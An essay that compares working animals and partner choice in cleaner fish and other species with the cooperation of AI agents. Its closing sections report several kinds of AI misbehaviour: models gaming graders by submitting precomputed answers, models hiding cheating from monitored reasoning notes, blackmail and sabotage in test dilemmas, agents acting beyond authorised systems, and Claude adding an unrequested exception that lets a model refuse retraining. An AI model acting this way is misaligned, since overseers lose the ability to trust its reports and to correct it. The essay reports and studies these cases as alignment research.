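Myanmar's timber elephants seem to have a chance to leave every evening, unlike a dog on a training field. The state timber company owns about half of the country's captive elephants. For decades, around half of all timber elephants came from the wild, according to *Faecal Glucocorticoid Metabolites and H/L Ratio Are Related Markers of Stress*. Catchers drove whole groups into stockades, or sedated or lassoed individual elephants. Calves born in the camps stay with their mothers until they are four or five, when handlers separate and tame them, which takes about a month. *Historical Account of Managing Overabundant Wild Asian Elephants in Myanmar* describes taming as a mixture of punishment, relief from discomfort and reward, and reports that calves at first resist and refuse food.

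A working elephant hauls logs for five to eight hours a day, with a rest in the hot season. In the evening its handlers release it into the forest. It finds its own food there and may mate with wild elephants, so it seems to have a good alternative to working.

*Influence of handler relationships and experience on health parameters* (Crawley, Liehrmann and colleagues, 2021) mentions two things that make it harder for a working elephant to leave. Handlers sometimes fetter its front legs, and every morning its mahout, the man who rides and looks after it, goes into the forest to collect it. The elephant doesn't have to come back by itself, but it has to be near enough to find and let him approach. Habit and the company of the other elephants in its work group probably help keep it nearby, but figures on how many elephants disappear are scarce, so nobody can say how much the fetters matter.

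An elephant's response depends at least somewhat on who is calling. Crawley and colleagues had mahouts stand at the end of a marked strip about eight metres long and call an elephant across. They recorded a response time in 55 of 72 tests with the elephant's own mahout and in 33 of 64 with another elephant's mahout. Elephants also responded faster to mahouts they had known for longer. If they obeyed only from a general fear of people giving commands, another elephant's mahout should have done about as well. But these results don't show that the elephants obeyed out of affection, since an elephant could also have learned exactly what its own mahout does when it refuses.

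Relationships between mahouts and elephants are often short. *Evaluating the Reliability of Non-Specialist Observers in the Behavioural Assessment* says a mahout may stay with one elephant for its whole life, but in Crawley and colleagues' samples the average pairing had lasted less than two years. Working-age elephants that had been with their mahouts longer had less muscle damage, but not lower levels of stress hormones.

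The clearest evidence of what force costs these animals is how many die. Lahdenperä, Mar and colleagues (2018), in *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants*, compared records of 2,072 captured elephants with 3,078 born in captivity. The captured ones were more likely to die, especially if they were older when caught. In the first year, capture added 2.7 percentage points to the risk of death for a five-year-old and 6.0 points for a forty-year-old. The extra risk then halved every 1.92 years:

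extra risk after t years = extra risk in the first year × (1/2)^(t / 1.92)

For an elephant caught at 20, the extra risk of death is 4.1 percentage points in the first year, about 2 points two years later and 0.7 points after five years. Over a decade, that adds up to roughly 12 extra deaths per hundred elephants.

The comparison leaves out deaths during capture. Earlier estimates of those death rates are about 30% for stockades, 10% for sedation and 5% for lassoing. The comparison also can't show the full harm of taming, because people tamed both groups. It measures only the harm from capture and from the harsher treatment that wild-caught elephants probably received afterwards. Some of these elephants may also have been different before capture, since catchers often sedated animals that had come into conflict with people.

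Still, the surviving elephants worked. A logging company that cared only about timber could conclude from these figures that capture was profitable, as long as there were more wild elephants to catch.

### A ring round a cormorant's neck

Fishers in China have long used cormorants to dive from boats and bring back fish. A ring or cord round the neck stops the bird from swallowing large fish, so the fisher can take them. In 1979 Pamela Egremont and Miriam Rothschild reported that some fishers let their birds eat every eighth fish. After bringing up seven, the birds refused to dive again until they were given their fish.

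The story is very thin evidence that cormorants can count, though people usually tell it to show that. It is a field observation, and nobody varied the number of fish to see what happened. The birds might have stopped because they were tired, or because they had learned that the fisher usually loosened the ring at about that point. Whichever explanation is right, the birds refused to work, and the ring couldn't make them dive because it only controls what they swallow.

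### Work that nobody can watch

A handler can punish poor work only after noticing it, which is hard with a search dog. The handler could plant explosives and punish the dog for missing them, but the dog would then feel pain near the smell it is supposed to seek. New Zealand trainers pair pain with smell in roughly this way to teach dogs to avoid kiwi.

Shocks can work without supervision when the animal's job is to leave something alone. The dogs in the lure study avoided the lure even when they were alone, at least on the field where they had been shocked. They also spent more time staring at it. Their training hadn't taught them anything better to do, whereas an untrained collie that sees a sheep wander off will often bring it back.

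There is little direct evidence on whether force makes animals less inventive. Vieira de Castro and colleagues cite a study in which dogs whose owners reported using more rewards were better at learning to touch a spoon with their nose. In their own mood test, dogs from reward-based schools learned which bowl held food in about 25 trials on average, compared with 29 or 30 for dogs from other schools, but the differences between pairs of groups weren't statistically reliable. Neither study randomly assigned dogs to training methods. These studies don't establish that an animal that gets hurt for wrong guesses will guess less, though it seems plausible.

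There is better evidence that force makes animals less willing to approach people. In Porto, dogs at the mostly aversive schools turned away from their trainer or owner about three times per filmed session, compared with 0.4 times at the reward-based schools. Turning away hardly affects the work of a dog on a leash, but it would be disastrous with a falcon, so falconers who manage a bird's hunger are still careful not to frighten it. Unwillingness to approach people may also partly explain why some wild dolphins and orcas reportedly left after people killed one of them. A mahout doesn't need an elephant to come willingly because he can walk out and fetch it, particularly if its front legs are tied.

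## Does being able to leave win a partner better treatment?

An elephant with its legs tied has to accept whatever its mahout offers. An animal that can switch partners might get better treatment, and biologists have tested this most thoroughly on coral reefs, where small fish clean larger ones. The larger fish that can go to another cleaner get served first. But cleaners bite them about as often as they bite fish of similar size that can't go elsewhere, which chase the cleaner instead of leaving.

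### Animals that trade

Biological market theory, which Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein set out in 1994, covers animals that exchange things, such as food for protection, and can pick or switch partners according to what they offer. Biologists call this partner choice. If the animals on one side can choose, those on the other have to compete by offering more, so the side in short supply should get better terms. Hammerstein and Noë (2016) argue in *Biological trade and markets* that the mere possibility of choosing partners stabilises many exchanges in which one side could otherwise cheat.

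Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, give an example from baboons. Females like to handle other females' infants, but the mother expects grooming first. Henzi and Barrett found that females groomed for longer when the group had fewer infants. Biological market theory deliberately leaves out force, much as most economic models leave out robbery. Even among baboons, though, how long a female groomed also depended on which female was dominant.

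A correlation like this can't show that having other options causes the better terms. Grinsted and Field (2017) tested whether it does in an experiment, reported in *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*. Subordinate wasps forage for a dominant breeder in exchange for a place in its group. When the researchers freed up nesting spots and provided additional nesting partners across whole subpopulations, the subordinates foraged less. They had more places to go, so the dominants had to accept less work from them.

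### Which client gets served first?

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, its clients. It keeps to a territory of a few cubic metres, called a cleaning station, and waits for clients there. One cleaner may have more than 2,000 client visits a day and eat about 1,200 parasites. But it prefers to eat the client's mucus, the protective layer over the skin and scales, so the client risks losing some of it at each visit.

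Some clients, which biologists call residents, live in such a small area that they can reach only one station, while others, called visitors, range over several. Market theory predicts that a cleaner will serve a visitor first, because a resident has to wait or come back later if it isn't served first.

At Ras Mohammed National Park in Egypt, Bshary recorded 66 occasions when a visiting fish and a resident fish asked for cleaning at the same moment. The cleaner went to the visitor 65 times. Cleaners also left a resident halfway through to serve a visitor 51 times, and left a visitor for a resident once. Bshary and Schäffer then followed 13 long-nosed parrotfish, a visiting species, for up to two hours each. After being served, a parrotfish typically returned to the same station for its next cleaning 60% of the time. After a cleaner ignored it in favour of another client, it typically never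 did.

Visitors might get better treatment because they are better meals. They tend to be larger, and larger fish carry more parasites. The visitor was the smaller fish on 33 of the occasions above, which counts against this explanation, but it could still have had more parasites for its size. In *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*, Bshary and Grutter removed any difference in food by replacing the clients with two plastic plates that carried equal amounts of prawn. If a cleaner started on the "resident" plate, the experimenters pulled the "visitor" plate away. If it started on the visitor plate, they left the resident plate in place, so the cleaner could eat from both.

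Twelve cleaners showed no clear preference in the first five trials, but in the next five, ten of them mostly went to the visitor plate first. The researchers then swapped the plates' roles. The cleaners were confused for a while, but by the last five trials eleven had switched their preference.

Learning that a partner won't wait can be hard. *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*, by Bshary and Noë, describes a later comparison in which all six adult cleaner fish learned a version of the task, while most of the chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys failed to learn it within 100 trials. Juvenile cleaners also failed, and adults from reefs with few fish did worse than adults from crowded ones. Cleaners seem to learn from experience that some clients won't wait, and being able to leave helps a client only if its partner has noticed that it can.

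### What clients do about bites

Clients jolt when a cleaner bites them, so an observer can count the bites. Market theory predicts that cleaners will bite visitors less than residents, because visitors can go to another station. The parrotfish went to a different station after about 90% of visits that ended in a bite, compared with 35% of visits that ended peacefully.

Residents can't go to another station, so they chase the cleaner. Chasing made up more than 60% of their responses to cheating, and it ended the interaction in 95% of 195 cases. It also seems to discourage further cheating. The next time the same two fish met, the typical cleaner didn't bite at all, compared with an average of about five jolts per 100 seconds. When Bshary compared harmless residents and visitors of similar size, he found no significant difference in how often cleaners bit them. Cleaners hardly ever bit predators,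 whether or not the predators had another station to go to, so the risk of being eaten evidently matters more to a cleaner than losing a client.

Chasing a cleaner is a form of partner control, which means changing a partner's behaviour by rewarding it, punishing it or ending the interaction. Unlike a punished falcon, a cleaner stays on its few cubic metres of reef and will meet the same resident again within minutes.

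For an experimental test, Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, gave 24 cleaners plates with seven pieces of prawn and seven pieces of a fish-flake mixture. Prawn stood in for mucus. At first, 91% of the first seven pieces the cleaners ate were prawn. The researchers then divided them into three groups of eight for six training sessions:

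- For one group, the plate did nothing.
- For another, the plate "fled" when the cleaner ate prawn. It came back after a minute, and left for two hours if the cleaner ate prawn again.
- For the third, the plate chased the cleaner round the tank for a second or two when it ate prawn. After a second piece, it chased the cleaner again and then left for two hours.

In the final test the plates stayed still whatever the cleaner ate. Cleaners from the untreated group now ate only prawn. All eight cleaners whose plate had chased them ate less prawn than before, as did seven of the eight whose plate had fled.

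The experiment shows that a client can make a cleaner eat against its preference by leaving. The evidence about chasing is weaker, because the chasing plate was also withdrawn after the second piece of prawn, so those cleaners may have been responding partly to the lost meal. The temptation was also fairly mild, since the flake mixture was two-thirds prawn.

The ability to leave may also protect clients that never use it. Clients that had just watched a peaceful cleaning almost always asked for one themselves, but those that had watched a conflict typically asked only 15% of the time. In 15 of 16 client species, cleaners bit their current client less when more visitors were nearby, while nearby residents had no clear effect. The results on visitors and residents were unpublished when Bshary and Noë reported them, and they wanted more data, but the pattern is what one would expect if cleaners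 were competing for clients that could still go elsewhere.

Bshary and Noë disagree about whether a bite is cheating. Noë thinks a cleaner that insists on some mucus may just be taking as much as clients will accept in return for cleaning, and that biting and chasing can be ways of negotiating. Bshary calls every bite cheating because it helps the cleaner and harms the client, and doubts that the fish negotiate. A parrotfish may simply like a station less after a bad experience there. The disagreement makes little difference to a client choosing where to go, but it affects what counts as better treatment. On Noë's view, a fish could be treated fairly and still lose some mucus.

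### When does cheating pay?

Whether a cleaner should fear a client's departure depends on how much it stands to lose. Let

- b be what a partner gains from an honest round,
- g be the extra it gains by cheating once,
- δ be the chance that there will be another round,
- q be the chance that the cheated partner leaves for good.

After the present round, the partners can expect δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) more rounds. Each is worth b, so the future of the partnership is worth δb/(1 − δ). A cheat gains g now and loses that future with probability q. Cheating therefore pays when

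g > qδb/(1 − δ)

If b and g are both 1 and δ is 0.8, the future is worth 4, so cheating is worthwhile only if q, the chance that the partner leaves, is below 0.25. If δ falls to 0.5, the future is worth only 1, and cheating is worthwhile unless the partner is certain to leave. The threshold is the same whether the cheater plans to cheat once or every round.

The formula assumes that a cheat whose partner leaves gets nothing afterwards. Usually it can find someone else. If the replacement is worth R, the condition becomes

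g > q(δb/(1 − δ) − R)

With δ back at 0.8 and a replacement worth 3, the cheat loses only 1 when its partner leaves, so it can cheat profitably at any q below 1. If the replacement is worth more than 3, it can cheat profitably even if every partner leaves. Similarly, a restaurant beside a busy tourist attraction loses little when unhappy customers leave, because new ones replace them.

### How much will a client put up with?

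The formula treats cheating as all or nothing, but a cleaner can bite a little or a lot. Johnstone and Bshary (2002), in *From parasitism to mutualism*, modelled how a client might limit the biting by ending the visit. In their model, only the cleaner can cheat. It chooses how heavily to bite, x, and the client responds by choosing how long to stay, t.

Johnstone and Bshary, in *Mutualism, market effects and partner control*, later restated and extended the model. Honest cleaning gives each fish a benefit of 1 − e^(−t/k), which rises quickly at first and then levels off as the parasites run out. A larger k means that it levels off more slowly. Biting costs the client xt and gives the cleaner cxt, where c is the temptation to cheat. In the original version, the client leaves once another moment of cleaning is worth less to it than the biting costs:

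(1/k)e^(−t/k) = x

If k and c are both 1, the client stays for a time of ln(1/x), and the cleaner's total is 1 − x + x ln(1/x). This total is highest when x is e⁻², or about 0.135.

| Biting | How long the client stays | Cleaner gets | Client gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Until the parasites are gone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.135 | 2.0 | 1.14 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

In this model, a greedy cleaner does worse than an honest one because the client leaves sooner, but a slightly dishonest cleaner does best. If the temptation to bite is half as strong, the cleaner does best by biting at a rate of about 0.05, and the client stays for 3 units of time instead of 2. Being able to leave keeps the client from losing out overall, but the cleaner still takes about two-fifths of what the client could have gained.

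The extended version adds a market in which cleaners and clients meet at random and have to search for their next partner, so a client leaves as soon as it could do better on average elsewhere. When clients outnumber cleaners, cleaners bite more because they can easily find replacement clients. When clients are scarce and the temptation to bite is weak, cleaners do best not to bite at all.

### Cheats can leave too

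Being able to leave also helps cheats, who can exploit one partner after another. Theorists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the standard repeated version, neither player can leave.

In 2004 Athena Aktipis simulated players who could move around as they played the repeated game. They followed a rule called Walk Away, summarized in *Principles of cooperation across systems* as "stay if things are good, otherwise leave". Pairs of cooperators stayed together, while pairs that included an exploiter broke up. Aktipis explains that exploiters therefore spent more time alone, so cooperation could do better than defection and spread. *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (2011) extended the rule to groups, with a similar result.

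That result depends on exploiters having to wait for their next victim. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each per round, and an exploiter gets 5 from a cooperator that then leaves. If the exploiter needs s rounds to find another cooperator, it averages 5/(1 + s) points per round. Cooperators who stay together do better only if s is more than two-thirds. In a crowded place where new partners are always available, the exploiter does better.

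*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) models the case with no wait for a new partner. A player who leaves gets a new partner before the next round, and the new partner knows nothing about the player's past. In this model, a population that cooperates from the first round can't last, because a player who defects and then leaves gets the highest possible payoff every round.

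The solution is for new partners to hold back at first. Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the partner 3, and chance events separate a pair after 20% of rounds. If everyone else cooperates from the start, cooperators average 2 points a round, and a player who defects and leaves every round averages 3. If everyone defects in the first round with a new partner and cooperates after that, cooperators average 1.6. A player who waits out the first round, defects in the second and leaves averages 1.33, because each new partnership starts with a round that earns nothing.

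In Graser and colleagues' simulations, average cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave than when they couldn't. The researchers caution against relying on the exact figure, because it depends on the range of benefits they tried, but the option to leave didn't lower cooperation under any combination of settings.

Two species of reef cleaner fish allow a rough comparison. The ordinary cleaner wrasse stays at its station, so it can't bite a client and then leave. A close relative, *Labroides bicolor*, roves over large areas and can approach clients instead of waiting for them. It causes more jolts and has more scales in its stomach than the ordinary cleaner wrasse. It serves clients better in the core of its range, where it is likely to meet them again, than at the edges.

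Bshary also found something like a cautious start when he moved cleaners to new stations. Resident clients often fled from the new cleaners or chased them for no apparent reason. The cleaners didn't bite the residents, and in about 80% of meetings they stroked them with their fins throughout, which prevents a cleaner from feeding. Visitors and the new cleaners behaved normally from the beginning. In Graser and colleagues' model, players are cautious because a new partner might leave, but on the reef the cautious clients were the ones that couldn't leave. Unlike a visitor, a resident that gets a bad cleaner can't go to another next time.

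### When is a threat to leave credible?

A partner may get better terms without leaving if the other side believes it would leave. In *How Threats Influence the Evolutionary Resolution of Within-Group Conflict*, Cant and Johnstone (2009) asked how such threats affect how animals divide the gains from cooperation. Cant later set out the reasoning for the simplest case, in which two unrelated animals share a fixed total, each can respond to what the other does, and either can end the partnership.

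Suppose that two animals, A and B, can produce 10 units together, and that A would get 2 units alone. What B ends up with depends on the share it could get by bargaining and on its outside option:

| What B would get by bargaining | What B would get if it left | What B ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

If B already gets 5, it can't credibly threaten to leave for 3 or 4, because it would lose by leaving. Under what economists call the outside option principle, an alternative helps B only if it is worth more than what B already gets. If A is the stronger bargainer and would otherwise give B only 1, the threat becomes credible, and A has to concede just enough to meet B's participation condition.

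A does best by pushing B close to the point of leaving, which is risky if A doesn't know exactly where that point is. If B's alternative is worth 3 and A gives B 2.9, A keeps 7.1 only until B leaves, and then has 2. Both animals would gain from a signal that B is close to leaving.

A threat that works is hard to observe because nobody has to carry it out. Wong and colleagues revealed one in a coral-dwelling goby, though the threat was to evict a partner rather than to leave it. Each subordinate goby stays smaller than the fish ranked above it. When the researchers paired two fish that were closer in size than they would be in the wild, the larger one evicted the smaller. In intact groups, subordinates stopped eating as they approached the size at which eviction became likely. Eviction would have hurt them a lot and the dominant fish only a little.

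A threat to leave is credible only if the subordinate would do better by leaving than by staying. Among animals that breed in groups, this often isn't the case, because many subordinates have nowhere good to breed and may inherit the territory if they stay. Cant found little evidence in 2010 that subordinates win a larger share of the breeding by threatening to go. Two experiments, one on a bee and one on a cichlid fish, changed the subordinates' outside options, but the way the group shared breeding stayed the same. In other experiments, researchers reduced the share of young that subordinate males fathered, and none of the males left.

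Paper wasp subordinates with more outside options did get easier terms, which makes them seem like an exception, but Grinsted and Field measured how much the subordinates worked, not how much they bred. A subordinate can forage less and see whether the dominant tolerates it, but it may get a larger share of the breeding only if the dominant gives some up. Outside options may therefore help an animal reduce its work more than they help it gain a larger reward, though the evidence comes from different species and nobody seems to have compared the two effects directly.

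### Where leaving protects nobody

Leaving does not protect a resident client, because it has no other cleaner to visit. If it swims away, it must either return to the same cleaner or keep its parasites, so it needs to defend itself by chasing the cleaner.

Leaving also doesn't help much if the partner doesn't mind. A stingy honey-hunter, for example, hardly misses one honeyguide. By the same logic, cleaner fish should treat clients worse when they have more than they can serve. Triki and colleagues tested this by removing almost half the cleaners from a reef. The remaining cleaners spent more of their time on visitors, but they didn't bite clients more or stroke them less.

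Bshary and Noë suggest that the extra food may explain this. A cleaner with plenty to eat might prefer mucus to parasites, but it also has less reason to risk being chased for one more mouthful. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (2025) supports part of that explanation. Well-fed cleaners were more cooperative in the field and in three experiments with real clients. When plates stood in for clients, well-fed cleaners were more cooperative only if the temptation was low, and they cheated if it was high. A partner that can easily replace its clients may still treat them decently if it isn't hungry. Even so, the clients on Triki's reef probably suffered, because fewer cleaners meant fewer cleanings.

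A fish can also lose too much by leaving. Fish of some visiting species jolt about 20 times per 100 seconds when they come to the station in large schools, compared with about 5 when they come alone. They can reach other stations just as easily in a school as alone. Bshary and Noë think the schooling fish put up with the bites because leaving the cleaner would mean leaving the school.

In Johnstone and Bshary's extended model, cleaners bite more when they can hinder a client's escape. Past a certain point, the client loses more than it gains, and the cleaner has become a parasite. A pufferfish that swims poorly is a likely example of such a client. Roche and colleagues saw it jolt in every interaction with an adult cleaner, at nearly every touch, which suggests that the cleaners weren't removing parasites at all. These pufferfish avoid adult cleaners when they can, but sometimes swim within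 reach of one by accident.

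## Which lessons carry over to the AI agents people now train?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as editing files, running code or sending messages. Several writers think working animals can teach people about such agents, even though an agent can't go hungry and has no wild relatives to join. They mostly use the comparison to work out who is to blame when a machine does harm and how far people should trust it. They say less about what keeps a machine cooperating, and on that question some lessons from animals carry over better than others.

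### Oxen, horses and combat dogs

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued for comparing robots with animals in her book *The New Breed*. In Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), she argued that people compare robots with humans out of habit, and so imagine them either rebelling or taking everyone's job. She thought an ox or a carrier pigeon was a better comparison because it adds to human abilities instead of copying them. Comparing robots with animals also makes blame easier to assign. Medieval courts put pigs on trial, with defence lawyers, but much older laws held people responsible when an ox gored a passer-by, and Darling wants the law to treat robots as those older laws treated oxen.

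Part of this is out of date. Darling relied on robots having narrow skills, but a single language model can now write software, draft a contract and plan a holiday. *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* (Lum, 2023) listed as a similarity that neither animals nor robots can communicate with people in natural language, but AI agents now can.

Some philosophers want to "domesticate" AI. They point out that a dog can live safely by household rules without understanding or agreeing to them, because people bred and trained it to do so, and that its owner is responsible if it bites someone. They think that, like a dog, an AI agent can't reflect on whether a rule is good, so developers should train it to behave acceptably rather than try to build a moral person. They also want developers to be more cautious with more autonomous agents and to keep responsibility for what the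 agents do.

In *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach Us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024) prefer the horse as a model for working with AI. A rider comes to trust a horse by learning to predict it, but remains responsible because even a good horse may bolt. They distinguish taming, which reduces the harm a powerful partner can do, from habituation, which gets it used to the places where it will work. They think general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT are too inconsistent to be trusted the way a rider trusts a horse, and suggest that models trained for one field might do better.

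The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, takes the combat assault dog as the main example. Wood wants soldiers who work with AI systems to see themselves as handlers, not users. A handler can't see into a dog's mind but has a feel for when it may misbehave, and Wood thinks trust depends more on this familiarity than on transparency. Wood also lists ways in which the comparison breaks down:

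- A network can spread one AI system's mistake across many machines, whereas a dog's mistake stays with the dog.
- Animals go wrong through fear or frenzy. AI systems go wrong through programming errors, bad or poisoned training data, or an enemy's electronic interference, so a handler has to watch for different signs.
- A dog's mistake usually belongs to one situation, but an AI system's mistake may point to a wider fault.
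- People form closer bonds with dogs, and soldiers should be readier to lose a machine. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, which rather defeats the purpose of sending one.
- A dog can show sincerity, and it is unclear how an AI system could.

A dog also has to get something out of the work, and it isn't obvious that an AI system does.

### What would leaving look like?

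An AI agent can stop cooperating in at least four ways. They differ a good deal in how easily a person would notice.

| What the agent does | A similar case among animals | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a request | Sled dogs that won't pull | A refusal, often with reasons |
| Ends the conversation | A dog that lifts its chin to stop the clippers | A closed chat |
| Gives less effort | A search dog that sniffs half-heartedly | Perhaps nothing |
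| Acts outside the systems it has permission to use | A sheepdog that keeps chasing after "that'll do" | Nothing, unless someone is monitoring |

A falcon that leaves can hunt wild prey, and a parrotfish can go to another cleaner. A language model that refuses a request doesn't go anywhere, and one that ends a chat only stops producing text in it. It is hard to say what its outside option is, or whether it has one. An agent that gets out of its authorised systems might gain more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* concluded from a July incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

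Evidence that AI agents deliberately slack is thin. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help write training documents that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception Lundqvist hadn't asked for, which let a model refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The model trained on these documents never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same method had worked for other odd beliefs. Lundqvist suspects that Claude disliked the task. When pressed, Claude said it had probably copied a common phrase. Lundqvist calls this evidence "highly anecdotal", and an honest misjudgement by Claude could have produced the same documents.

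### Is reward in training a kind of pay?

In reinforcement learning, a common stage of AI training, a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores the attempts. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. People call the score a reward, but the model can't keep or use it.

A toy example shows the difference from pay. Suppose a model that finds a fault in its own work either reports it or hides it, and let d measure how strongly its training favours reporting:

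chance of reporting = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

At first d is 0 and the chance is 50%. If each well-graded report adds 0.5 to d, the chance rises to 62% after one report, 88% after four and 99% after ten. Real algorithms work in the same general way, but they adjust billions of numbers by varying amounts.

Suppose the developer then stops training and releases the model. Its d stays at 5, and it keeps reporting faults without ever earning another point. A training reward only teaches, while meat both teaches a falcon to return and feeds it. The falcon gets hungry again every day, so the falconer has to keep providing meat.

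The lesson about rewarding cooperation therefore mostly doesn't carry over to AI agents. A falconer has to keep rewarding a bird well enough that it doesn't do something else, whereas an AI developer changes what the agent tends to do, which is closer to breeding an animal than to rewarding it for each task. This saves the developer from having to keep rewarding good behavior, but it also makes bad habits last. If the grader mistakenly rewarded hiding faults during training, the released model would go on hiding them, and no customer could correct this by withholding a reward.

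### What if an AI agent wants nothing?

Many people would say that rewards fail for a simpler reason: an AI system doesn't want anything. It has no body to keep alive and doesn't get hungry or tired. The philosophers who favour domestication hold that nothing can go well or badly for such a system. They conclude that people may take all the benefits of working with it and leave it all the burdens, which few people would now say about a dog.

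Shifts in a model's apparent preferences give this view some support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested an older Claude model in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, whereas a collie stays interested in sheep whatever it is called. The model's tendency towards sabotage seems to come partly from the role it is playing rather than from settled desires.

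Even without wants or feelings, a model can tend towards staying or leaving, just as a thermostat turns on the heating when someone opens a window to cool the room. The participation condition requires only that tendency. If the view that AI agents have no wants is right, nobody can pay an agent or wrong it by working it too hard, but its handler still has to find out whether it did the job.

No accepted test can show whether a machine feels anything, and a model's statements are poor evidence because it learned to talk from people who do have feelings. Darling argues for treating robots decently whether or not they feel. Times Higher Education's *The New Breed* explains that philosophers such as Kant opposed cruelty to animals because of what it does to people, and that Darling extends this to robots: "Even if they themselves can't feel, we might feel for them."

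### Can training do what breeding did for the sheepdog?

AI developers can't list every situation an agent will meet, so they want one that, like the Border Collie, copes with situations nobody trained it for. Through character training, they try to give a model general values and dispositions, and hope that it acts on them in unfamiliar circumstances.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They measured its training text in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a single word.

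| Extra training | Amount of text | How often the model chose the unethical option |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

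About ten thousand examples of good behaviour, in situations very like the test, made surprisingly little difference. Examples that included reasons worked much better. Examples of advice were the most efficient, even though the AI in them only talks to a person and never acts. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and without that step the rate was 19%.

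A low score on the dilemmas could also mislead. Training on cases like the test did not improve behaviour on separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did better on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like cases, hardly ever used blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The search dogs showed a somewhat similar gap when they passed on training days and then missed most of the explosives in the school.

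Breeders developed the collie from traits the wolf already had. A language model's equivalent inheritance is the human writing it first learns from, which includes a lot of science fiction about treacherous machines. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as its training text suggested an AI would. They therefore trained a model on invented stories of AIs behaving well, along with documents about the constitution. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in their experiments such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

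OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success from training a model, partway through its development, on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about bad AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it's difficult to say why their results differ.

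Rewarding good traits directly has also had mixed results. OpenAI reported broad improvements after rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model in *Beneficial Trait RL*, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

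The lesson from sheepdogs transfers in part. Giving an agent a general disposition seems to work better than drilling it case by case, at least in Anthropic's experiments. But AI developers can't yet count on anything as dependable as a collie pup's urge to stalk. Breeding can fail too, as it did with the Maremmas that guarded milk cans, but a shepherd can see that failure. A developer may not discover that a model behaves well only in a narrow range of situations until the model meets one outside that range.

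### Grading work that nobody can check

A handler who rewards every alert teaches a search dog to give false ones. This lesson applies almost unchanged to AI agents, and it matters more for them because so much of their training consists of grading.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When a task called for a faster program, o3 found the answer the grader had already computed and submitted that. On another set of tasks, it cheated less than 1% of the time. METR thought the rates differed mainly because o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. Newer models still have the problem. Lindsey lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the unwanted behaviour of Claude and other systems.

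Cheating can pay even under a strict grader. Suppose a model can't solve 400 of its training tasks. On each one it can admit failure and score 0, or fake a result. If the grader catches 90% of the fakes and also scores them 0, faking brings in 40 points and honesty brings in none, so training pushes the model towards faking. If each fake that the grader catches costs a point, faking loses 320 points overall. In general, with a penalty of k points, faking pays when

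chance that the grader catches a fake < 1 / (1 + k)

The grader has to catch half the fakes if the penalty is 1, but only a fifth if it is 4.

Penalising an AI agent can teach it to hide its misbehaviour, a drawback that dog handlers don't face. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating in the notes it makes while reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in the notes. Such notes are also becoming less useful for monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

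The grader's standard for good work may also be wrong. To choose training examples, Kutasov and colleagues tried the model that Anthropic used to score Claude's answers. This worked even less well than choosing examples in which the AI simply behaved, apparently because the model's scores were a poor guide to how an AI should act in such dilemmas.

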